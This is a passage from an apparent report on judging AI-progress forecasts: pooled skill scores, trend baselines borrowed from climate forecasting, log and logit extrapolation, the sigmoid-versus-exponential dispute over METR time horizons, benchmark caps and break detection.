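A skill score can also mislead when each benchmark has a perfectly steady trend, if the evaluator pools benchmarks with different trends. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate this with an imaginary planet that has two small islands, where no one can forecast the weather beyond knowing each island's usual climate. Temperatures vary around an average of +*α* on the first island and −*α* on the second, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate, so they should have no skill.

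Hamill and Juras simulate 40,000 days per island and score the forecasts on whether the temperature will be above zero. Across both islands, this happens half the time, so the usual calculation uses a probability of 0.5 as its reference. The further apart the islands' climates are, the higher the skill score, even if the forecaster knows only each island's climate and can't predict how one day will differ from another. If *α* is 1, for example, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. A forecaster who always gives these two probabilities has an average squared error of about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the reference, so the skill score is 0.47. If *α* is 2, the score is 0.91 (own calculations).

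The same applies to benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator asks whether the top score on each of twenty benchmarks will rise by more than ten points this year. Ten are fast and do this in 90% of years, and ten are slow and do it in 10%. A forecaster who knows only which are which, which they could learn from last year's leaderboards, forecasts 90% for the fast group and 10% for the slow one. Their average squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a reference forecast of 50% every time. That gives them a skill score of 0.64 against that reference, but zero against one that uses each group's own rate (own calculations).

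Pooling also gives the most weight to the questions where the baseline does worst. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras give an example with two places where a forecaster puts the chance of at least 5 mm of rain at 5%. Neither place gets that much. At the first, the usual frequency is also 5%, so the forecaster's skill is 0. At the second it is 25%, and the skill is 0.96. Adding up the errors before dividing gives an overall skill of 0.923, well above the average of 0.48, because nearly all of the baseline's error comes from the second place.

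In an invented example with a no-change baseline, a forecaster predicts a gain of 19 points on a fast-moving benchmark and 4 points on a slow one. The actual gains are 20 and 2.

| | No-change error (points) | Forecaster's error (points) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast benchmark | 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Slow benchmark | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Errors added up, then divided | 22 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Average of the two skill scores | | | 0.48 |

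The total of 0.86 hardly reflects the slow benchmark. In another of Hamill and Juras' simulations, the event to be forecast is a temperature above 2, and the forecasts are worthless on the first island and good on the second. They use the equitable threat score, which measures how often forecasters correctly predict an event, after allowing for lucky hits. When the event is about equally rare on both islands, the combined score is 0.19, near the midpoint of the two islands' scores. When temperatures on the second island vary three times as much, the event becomes far more common there, and the combined score jumps to 0.50. Yet the forecasts on the first island are still worthless, and the second island's own score rises only from 0.42 to 0.53.

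The effect can be large in real data too. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of at least 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, for January and February of 25 years. With all locations pooled, the equitable threat score was about 0.415. The same forecasts scored about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rains that much, scored each group separately and took the weighted average.

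Hamill and Juras consider the objection that the pooled score correctly measures skill relative to the pooled climate. They accept that people can calculate skill this way but think they shouldn't, because readers will draw the wrong conclusion and the inflated scores make it harder to see which forecaster is better. I think the objection is a little stronger for benchmarks than for islands, because everyone on an island knows its climate, while finding out how fast an obscure benchmark is moving can take some work. Still, readers will take "skill 0.64" to mean that the forecaster predicted what would happen, when the forecaster may only have looked up what had already happened.

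An evaluator can fix the calculation by scoring fast and slow benchmarks separately and then averaging the skill scores. Another fix is to change the question so that the base rate is the same for every benchmark, for instance by asking whether each will gain more than its own typical gain. Hamill and Juras warn that separate scores are unstable when the groups are small, and AI benchmarks don't have 25 years of daily data. Scoring every benchmark on its own would bring back the tiny denominators that make single-question skill scores extreme, so using a few groups of benchmarks with similar speeds is a reasonable compromise.

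They also recommend running the reference forecasts through the same calculation before publishing a skill score, to check that they get zero. For AI forecasts, this would mean scoring an imaginary contestant who always continues each benchmark's own trend. If that contestant gets 0.6, anyone can get 0.6 just by continuing trends, so a tournament winner with 0.65 has shown much less skill than that score would normally indicate.

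### Skill from a warming climate

Seasonal temperature forecasters have dealt with a trend for decades. They usually take a past 30-year period and divide its temperatures into three equally common classes: below, near and above normal. The reference forecast gives each class a probability of one third. In a warming climate, this is like a no-change forecast that starts from an old value. By 2008, for example, the middle of the 1971–2000 period was more than 20 years in the past.

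Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, examined forecasts that the International Research Institute for Climate and Society issued from 1997 to 2008. In the tropics, the forecasters gave above-normal temperatures an average probability of 43%, and these occurred 68% of the time. The forecasters favored warmth by much too little, but enough to get a good score. Their ranked probability skill score, which is based on squared errors in the probabilities, was 0.174 for the tropics. Issuing their average probabilities for every place and season, regardless of conditions, would have scored about 0.20 on the overall frequencies (own calculation). Because the two scores average over places differently, this doesn't show that the forecasters did worse than a constant forecast, but it does show that constantly favoring warmth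 is enough to produce a score of that size.

To find out what the forecasters knew beyond the trend, Barnston and colleagues used a second measure. They paired cases with different outcomes, such as a warm season and a cool one, and counted how often the forecasts correctly indicated which was which. Guessing scores 50%, and so does leaning toward the same outcome by the same amount every time, because that treats both seasons alike. The table compares forecasts of temperature with forecasts of rainfall, which has no such uniform trend. The forecasts are for land outside the tropics and were issued half a month ahead.

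| | Skill against the fixed 30-year reference | Pairs told apart correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.064 | 52.2% |
| Rainfall | 0.001 | 51.8% |

Temperature forecasts had skill by the first measure and rainfall forecasts had practically none, but by the second measure the two were almost equally close to guessing. Most of the temperature forecasts' apparent advantage outside the tropics therefore seems to come from the warming. In the tropics, temperature forecasts were also better than rainfall forecasts at telling seasons apart (61.9% against 56.2%), so some of the advantage there was real.

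The US Climate Prediction Center's official seasonal temperature forecasts have done worse than a rule that predicts above-normal temperatures everywhere, every time. *Evaluating CPC's Operational Seasonal Temperature Forecasts* (Baxter, 2016) compared the two over the period since 1995, on a scale where 0 means as many hits as chance would give and 100 means all hits. The official forecasts averaged 13.01 and the rule 21.33, which corresponds to being right about 42% and 48% of the time (own calculation). The rule did better except when it was cold, even though the center's forecasters had climate models and several statistical tools.

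An "always warm" rule is as fixed as the forecaster who always says 15, but it deserves to be taken more seriously because its record is longer. A forecaster who always leans the same way may do well for one year by luck, but the "always warm" rule did well on average over two decades, through warm and cold seasons, because the climate was warming. The rule is better described as knowledge of that trend, which should be built into the baseline.

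Baxter (2017), in *Improving CPC's Handling of Long-term Temperature Trends*, describes a Climate Prediction Center tool that simply predicts the average of the past 15 years. Baxter writes that the tool has skill only because the 30-year reference is out of date, and that it stops being useful once the 15-year average becomes the reference. Even the 15-year average is out of date in a warming climate, since next year should be warmer than the middle of the past 15 years.

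### When noticing a trend deserves credit

Predicting a trend is still useful. The Climate Prediction Center would have made better forecasts if its staff had taken the warming more seriously, and a person who predicted in 2023 that AI benchmark scores would keep climbing was more useful than one who predicted that they would stop. But Mason (2012), in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, a chapter of a handbook on forecast verification, warns that evaluators who ignore trends may mistake worthless forecasts for skillful ones. Even a correlation between forecasts and outcomes can mislead them. If a score goes 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and someone predicts 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every forecast is half the true value. Mason also thinks one can argue that the successful prediction of a trend should at least be acknowledged. One solution in the chapter is to measure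 skill in predicting the trend separately from skill in predicting year-to-year changes, and to report both.

For benchmarks, this is easy to do, because error ratios multiply:

forecaster's error ÷ no-change error = (forecaster's error ÷ trend error) × (trend error ÷ no-change error)

At a horizon of one year, the well-informed forecaster has a squared error of 20, compared with 25 for the drift forecast and 125 for no change. The forecaster's error is 0.8 times the drift forecast's, which is 0.2 times the no-change error, so the forecaster's error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 times the no-change error. Subtracting each ratio from 1 gives skill scores of 0.84 for the forecaster against no change, 0.20 for the forecaster against the drift forecast, and 0.80 for the drift forecast against no change. Reporting all three shows that most of the 0.84 comes from the trend, and that the 0.20 measures only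 the forecaster's improvement over the trend, not how predictable the benchmark was.

How much credit the forecaster deserves for the 0.80 depends on what others could have known when the forecast was made. If the trend was already visible in published scores, a simple formula would have found it, and the forecaster deserves no extra credit for finding it too. If most informed people expected progress to stop and the forecaster did not, the forecast was valuable, and comparing it with their forecasts will show that. But expecting progress to continue was a single judgment, so it should count once, however many benchmarks it was right about.

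The case for giving a forecast full credit is strongest when the benchmark is new, because a drift formula can't produce a forecast from a single round of scores. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, judged at its launch how soon models might pass 50%, when the exam had no past growth to extrapolate. The right baseline for that judgment is a rule based on how fast scores rose on earlier tests.

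## On which scale should scores be extrapolated and errors measured?

A trend forecast assumes that the next step will be as large as earlier ones, so it depends on what counts as an equal step. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 10% to 20% in a year. The table shows the score that an equal step would give from each of three higher starting points.

| Scale | From 40% | From 80% | From 90% |
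|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points (add 10) | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Log (multiply the score by 2) | 80% | 160% | 180% |
| Logit (multiply the odds by 2.25) | 60% | 90% | 95.3% |

### What each scale assumes

Extrapolating in percentage points assumes that the best model will answer the same number of additional questions correctly each year, however hard the remaining ones are. Extrapolating in logs assumes that the number of correct answers grows by a constant factor, which can only last while the score is low. Extrapolating in logits assumes that the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor, so near the top of the scale the remaining errors shrink by a roughly constant share each year.

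Logits are the natural choice for a capped score because a forecast extrapolated in logits can't pass the cap. A blog post, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, describes what can happen on another scale. A curve fitted to GPQA Diamond scores was heading above 100%, which is impossible, and it overestimated all eight of the latest models on the graph. One graph can't establish that the logit scale is right.

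A time horizon has no cap, so the log scale suits it. This turns out to be nearly the same assumption as using logits for a capped score. METR's formula for the probability of success can be rewritten as

ln(odds of success) = *β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)

where *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the human time for the task. If *β* is the same for every model, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Steady growth in logits on tasks of a given length is then the same thing as steady doubling of the horizon. The condition seems reasonable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a version with one shared *β* predicted held-out results better than METR's version with separate values on 11 of 12 measures.

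Using logs also keeps some measurement errors from affecting the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues in METR's own software than the people who maintained it. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. It would change if the factor varied with task length. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real software, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's annotators underestimated the human times mainly for the easiest tasks.

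Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth did not slow once the frontier had passed 30 minutes, but a trend fitted while the frontier was in the flat range could have overstated later growth.

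Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no available scale measures AI capability in equal steps. If minutes were such a scale, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it, since the time horizon rose from 320 minutes to about 720. Logits have the same problem, because the spacing between models depends on assuming a logistic curve, and other curves can fit benchmark results just as well. This is a serious objection to claims that AI itself is accelerating, but it matters less for judging forecasts, because the forecaster predicted a score rather than a capability. A baseline only needs a scale on which the score has grown steadily, and a backtest can check that.

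### Measuring the errors

The scale also affects how large an error appears once the outcome is known. If a forecaster predicts a horizon of 2 minutes and the actual horizon is 1 minute, the squared error is 1, but if the forecast is 200 minutes and the actual horizon is 100, the squared error is 10,000. Both forecasts are too high by a factor of two, so their errors are equal on a log scale.

In a comparison between two forecasting curves, the choice can reverse the result. The numbers here are invented.

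| True horizon | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 | 2.2 |
| 20 minutes | 25 | 22 |
| 200 minutes | 195 | 160 |
| Mean squared error in minutes | 18 | 535 |
| Mean squared error in natural logs | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Curve A looks 30 times better than curve B when errors are measured in minutes, because only the longest horizon has much influence on the result. On a log scale, curve B looks about eight times better, because it is never off by more than 20%, while curve A misses the shortest horizon by a factor of two.

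Epidemiologists face the same choice, since infections can also grow exponentially. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that for a series growing from a known starting value, the error in logs is the error in the predicted growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed:

|ln(forecast) − ln(outcome)| = *t* × |predicted growth rate − actual growth rate|

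Measuring errors on the original scale favors forecasts of slow growth. Suppose a time horizon of 100 minutes doubles twice, to 400. A forecaster who predicted three doublings, to 800, missed by 400 minutes, while a no-change forecast missed by only 300. The no-change forecast has the smaller error even though it was two doublings too low and the forecaster was one doubling too high. On a log scale, the forecaster's error is half that of the no-change forecast.

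Bosse and colleagues tested the effect of scale on the scores of seven models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. On the original scale, models scored worst when they predicted further growth after a wave had peaked. On the log scale, missing the start of a wave hurt scores relatively more. For any single target, the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same, but their average performance relative to one another changed considerably. The combined forecast of all the teams ranked first on both scales. For cases, the baseline was one of the two models whose relative performance changed most, so reporting skill against a baseline on only one scale can mislead.

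"Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales" recommends scoring forecasts on the log scale as well as the original scale, since large absolute errors can matter most to public health. It advises taking logs of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, because taking logs of the finished scores can reward overconfidence. A common way to handle zeros is to add a small constant to every value, but the size of the constant affects the result. If the forecast is 2% and the outcome is 0%, the error in natural logs is 1.1 after adding one percentage point to both and 3.0 after adding 0.1 points (own calculation).

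For time horizons, then, it makes sense to use logs for both the trend and the errors. For percentage scores, the trend and the errors can be on different scales. A miss of one point between 98% and 99% is about 18 times as large in logits as a miss between 50% and 51% (own calculation), so a few disputed questions on a nearly solved test could decide whether the forecaster beats the baseline. Extrapolating in logits and measuring errors in points avoids this. But it gives little weight to progress near the cap, so an evaluator who cares about rare failures should report errors in logits too. The forecaster and the baseline need to be scored on the same error scale, chosen before the results are in.

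### The sigmoid and the exponential

In 2026, the choice of scale played a large part in a dispute about METR's time horizons. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its turning point and then levels off:

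horizon = *γ* ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)))

Here *d* is the release date, *γ* is the ceiling, and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ set the steepness and timing. Ge and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared error in minutes. This put the turning point at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. METR had earlier dismissed a sigmoid. Ge and colleagues say it did so because the sigmoid's turning point lay far in the future.

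METR's exponential is a straight line through the logs of the horizons. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27.37 for their sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes (own calculation). They cautioned that the comparison wasn't fair, because the two curves had been fitted to minimize different kinds of error, and that both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves.

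Measuring errors in minutes conceals how badly the sigmoid fits the early models. On the task set of the time, METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 for Grok 4, released in July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at its turning point in June. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the turning point, which implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. If the curve also passed through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, it would have given GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about six seconds. METR's estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes, some 50 times longer, but this miss adds only 28 squared minutes to the total squared error. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by just 20% would add about 1,200 (own calculations, from an approximate reconstruction of the curve).

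Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau. Their second model multiplies a system's base ability by a factor for reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that developers began training into models in 2024, to get its horizon. Each component follows its own sigmoid. As one levels off, another can rise, so the product can look exponential for as long as new breakthroughs arrive. They estimated turning points of November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Within this framework, the mean squared error was 203.69 with sigmoid components and 2,874.67 with exponential ones. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened afterward, so results from early 2026 couldn't have been used to distinguish the two.

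Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. A later version for ICML, a machine learning conference, kept that aim and called for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts, but had a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

In May, Scott Alexander criticized the analysis in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Alexander listed it first among mistaken predictions that a trend would level off, ahead of repeated forecasts that solar power installations would stop accelerating and that falling birth rates would stabilize. Alexander argued that every exponential trend ends eventually, but not necessarily when someone analyzes it, and compared the sigmoid with the next model released, which had not followed it.

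The table compares METR's later estimates with both curves, in minutes. The sigmoid column uses the approximate ceiling of 200 minutes. The exponential column starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run rate. Both columns are this report's calculations for the dates on which METR published its estimates.

| Model | METR's estimate | Sigmoid | Exponential |
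|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 289 | under 200 | 192 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 720 | under 200 | 240 |
| Best public model, November 2026 | up to 1,620 | under 200 | 631 |

Ge and colleagues did not include the first estimate, which was public seven weeks before their paper. That estimate alone would not have refuted the sigmoid, since METR's interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, lies entirely above the sigmoid's ceiling. By then METR had changed its task set, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about 310 minutes, less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6.

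The last row comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The change of tasks makes the exact ratio unreliable, but the estimate is about eight times the sigmoid's ceiling and 2.6 times the exponential. The exponential was also too low, because growth had sped up. Ge and colleagues' two-part curve did no better, since it was below METR's exponential from July on. These results concern tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

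Alexander's alternative to fitting curves is Lindy's Law, under which a trend we know nothing else about will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. If it has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts another *s* years is *T* ÷ (*T* + *s*). Dating the trend from 2019 gives *T* = 7, so the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. This result depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that separate trends for models with and without reasoning fit best on three of four measures. If the current trend began with the first reasoning model, in September 2024, the chance of a change within two years of Alexander's essay was about 55% (own calculation). The change could be another speed-up, so neither number is the probability of a plateau.

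### Why a good fit to the past doesn't settle it

An exponential is the limit of a sigmoid as its ceiling goes to infinity. When both are fitted to the same data with the same measure of error, the sigmoid can therefore always match the exponential's fit. It will usually fit slightly better, even when the true growth is exponential, because its extra parameter lets it follow some of the noise.

An exponential and a sigmoid that start out identical differ very little until the sigmoid nears its ceiling. For example, when the exponential has reached 100 minutes, it is still close to two such sigmoids, one with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes and the other with a ceiling of 10,000.

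| Curve | Now | Five doublings of the exponential later |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 3,200 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 10,000 | 99 | 2,424 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 | 91 | 762 |

METR's estimates have error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, so they are too imprecise to show a difference of 9%. METR says it doesn't use a sigmoid partly because, when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

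A statistical reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), found the same problem with real data. It compared four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, one of the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027, and the leveling curve almost never did. The comparison used a leave-one-out score, which tests how well a curve predicts individual results left out of the fit. This score can't show which curve forecasts best, because the left-out results come from the same period as the rest.

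A backtest is better because it fits each curve only to results from before a cutoff. Epoch AI ran one on eight curves, measuring their errors mainly over the six months after each cutoff. It used the logs of METR's horizons, so a straight line again meant exponential growth. But none of the eight was a sigmoid, the curve at the center of the dispute, so the test compared only steady and accelerating growth. Adding a sigmoid would take little work, but the backtest could still only show which curve had forecast better so far, and it couldn't detect a plateau that hasn't started yet.

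### Ceilings below 100%

Percentage scores do have a known upper limit, but the highest attainable score may be lower. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Guessing creates a floor in a similar way. Epoch AI corrects one of its measures for both:

adjusted score = (score − guessing rate) ÷ (maximum − guessing rate)

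On a test with four choices per question, random guessing gives an average score of 25%. If the highest attainable score is 90%, a score of 64% is (64 − 25) ÷ (90 − 25), or 60%, of the attainable range.

A wrong cap has little effect on a trend at low scores but a large one near the top. Suppose a score rose from 60% to 75% in a year, on a test where guessing would score 0%. With a cap of 100%, the odds doubled from 60/40 (1.5) to 75/25 (3). Two more years of doubling give odds of 6 and 12, or scores of 85.7% and 92.3%. With a cap of 90%, the odds are replaced by the score divided by its distance from 90%. This ratio grew by a factor of 2.5, from 60/30 (2) to 75/15 (5). Two more years at that rate give ratios of 12.5 and 31.25, or scores of 83.3% and 87.2%. The forecasts differ by 2.4 points after one year and 5.1 after two, and if the true cap is 90%, the 92.3% forecast is higher than any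 model could score.

If the true cap on scores is 90% and progress is steady on a scale corrected for that cap, someone who assumes a cap of 100% will see a slowdown.

| Year | Score | Yearly gain in logits, cap of 100% | Yearly gain in logits, cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | | |
| 1 | 75% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 87.2% | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 88.9% | 0.16 | 0.92 |

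The opposite mistake, assuming too low a cap, makes steady progress look like acceleration. If the true cap is 100% and the odds double each year, the scores might be 60%, 75% and 85.7%. Assuming a cap of 90% gives log-odds gains of 0.92 and then 1.39. The next year's score is 92.3%, which is above the assumed cap, so its log-odds are undefined.

The choice of cap can also affect how much credit a forecaster gets. If someone predicted 84% for year 2 and the score was 83.3%, their skill score is 0.72 against the baseline with a cap of 100%. They have no measurable skill against the baseline with a cap of 90%, because its forecast was exactly right. The forecaster may have known about the faulty questions, which deserves credit if they found the faults themselves, but not if the benchmark's makers had already published the error rate.

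Having experts check a random sample of questions is a safer way to estimate the cap than using the scores, which runs into the same difficulty as estimating a sigmoid's ceiling. But if the experts find 10 faulty questions in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%, so the cap could be anywhere from 84% to 96%. In the example, a 96% cap gives forecasts of 84.9% for year 2 and 90.5% for year 3, while an 84% cap gives 81.1% and 83.1% (own calculations). Any cap is also only approximate, because a model can match a wrong answer key by luck or by having seen it in training.

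Time horizons are less exposed to this problem at the usual 50% success rate, but not at higher rates. METR says it doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success partly because the estimate would be sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks in a set are impossible, no model can succeed on 99% of the set, however short the tasks are.

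## How much history should a trend baseline use when growth changes pace?

The builder of a trend baseline has to choose which years to estimate the growth rate from. If growth never changed pace, it would be best to use as many years as possible, because averaging over more years cancels more of the noise. After a structural break, however, including the earlier years pulls the estimate toward a pace that no longer holds. Dropping those years makes the estimate more current but also noisier.

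### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a score grew by 10 points a year for three years, then changed pace a year ago. Each year's gain also includes random variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. A trend baseline has to forecast the score one year ahead.

If true growth is now 20 points, the average gain over all four years will tend to be 12.5, which is 7.5 too low. That bias adds 7.5² = 56.25 to the expected squared error of the drift estimate, and the surprises add 5² ÷ 4 = 6.25, for a total of 62.5. Last year's gain alone has no bias but includes one year's surprise in full, so its expected squared error is 5² = 25. If true growth is now only 12 points, the four-year average will tend to be just 1.5 points too low, and its expected squared error is 1.5² + 6.25 = 8.5, compared with 25 for last year's gain.

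The table gives the same figures for intermediate windows and for a medium-sized break (own calculations). Unpredictable variation in the coming year adds another 25 to every entry.

| Fitting window | Growth is now 12 | Growth is now 15 | Growth is now 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Last two years | 13.5 | 18.8 | 37.5 |
| Last three years | 10.1 | 19.4 | 52.8 |
| All four years | 8.5 | 20.3 | 62.5 |

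When growth is now 15, the two-year window does best, although half of it predates the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) make the general point in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that even a forecaster who knows exactly when the break happened can gain by including some earlier data, because doing so may greatly reduce variance while adding only a little bias.

With *n* years before the break and *m* years since, using everything beats using only the years since the break when

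(change in growth)² < *σ*² × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the yearly surprises. In the example, the change has to exceed 5.8 points a year before it pays to throw the old data away. After a second year at the new pace, the threshold falls to 4.6 (own calculations).

### How AI's pace has changed

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reports their extrapolation that AI could automate a month's worth of human software development by 2032. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt looked at each year separately and found a shorter doubling time in 2025 than in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the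 doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Redwood Research | 2025, up to GPT-5 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | recent models, as of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10.1-fold |

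The last row comes from a harder set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put growth at about tenfold per year after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, compared with about threefold per year before 2024.

A baseline that kept the old rate would fall behind quickly. Over 12 months, a seven-month doubling time gives growth of 2^(12/7), or 3.3 times, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives 2^(12/3.6), or 10.1 times. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, the old rate leads to 89 hours and the new one to 272 (own calculations). Compared with a baseline that far behind, forecasters who habitually predict fast progress would look more skilled than they are.

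The Epoch Capabilities Index provides evidence from other benchmarks by combining many tests into a single estimate of a model's general ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend between the lines and chose April 8, 2024. The fitted lines rise by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

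Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using two criteria that penalize extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, it scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore good, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI later used data up to September 2026, separated reasoning models from earlier ones, and found growth of 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others.

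The speed-up may not extend to every kind of task. Of the four measures that Epoch AI examined in April 2026, the three that clearly accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which is built from a coding test called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

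Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Someone forecasting a benchmark should therefore take the growth rate from that benchmark or from closely related ones. A speed-up on checkable coding tasks is weak evidence about the pace of progress on a test of messy office work.

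Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, shows another break in trend. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's latest models. From these data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

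The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier pace was slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Benchmark scores rose a great deal in those years, so a trend in loss can't replace a trend in scores. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though OpenAI admits that its held-out data are limited. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

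If the loss figures are right, and if METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled around October 2025, then a window that starts in 2024 may also contain a change in growth rate. A baseline fitted to that window would then average two different rates, even though it leaves out everything before the first speed-up.

### Why breaks are clear only afterwards

In the example, a gain of 20 points in one year is two standard deviations above the old rate of 10. That may be a sign of a break, but a gain that large would happen by chance about once in 44 years, and more often if the analyst is watching twenty benchmarks. Smaller breaks take much longer to detect. If the old rate is known exactly, the average gain since a break differs from it by two standard errors after (2*σ*/change)² years. This is one year for a change of 10 points, four years for a change of 5 and 25 years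 for a change of 2 (own calculations). Missing the smallest breaks adds little error to a baseline's forecasts. Medium-sized breaks are more troublesome because they add more error, and do so for years before anyone can be confident that they happened.

Time horizons also have measurement error. Suppose METR's error bars, a factor of two in each direction, are 95% intervals, and the errors for two models released a year apart are independent. If the horizon really doubles every 3.6 months, the doubling time calculated from those two models could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6.2 months. With models two years apart, the range narrows to 3.0–4.6 months (own calculations). Errors that both models share, for instance because a task is easier than its human time suggests, would partly cancel out and make the estimate more precise.

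The 2024 break illustrates these difficulties. Epoch AI dated it to April of that year using data from 20 months later, and the 90% range for the date still ran from March 2023 to August 2024. At about the same time, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, described the whole frontier with one straight line. Converted to the index's scale, the line's slope is about 13 points a year, with a 95% interval of 11 to 16 (own calculation, using the two models that fix the scale). That interval includes the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period after the break, so a baseline built on that line would have been only a little slow.

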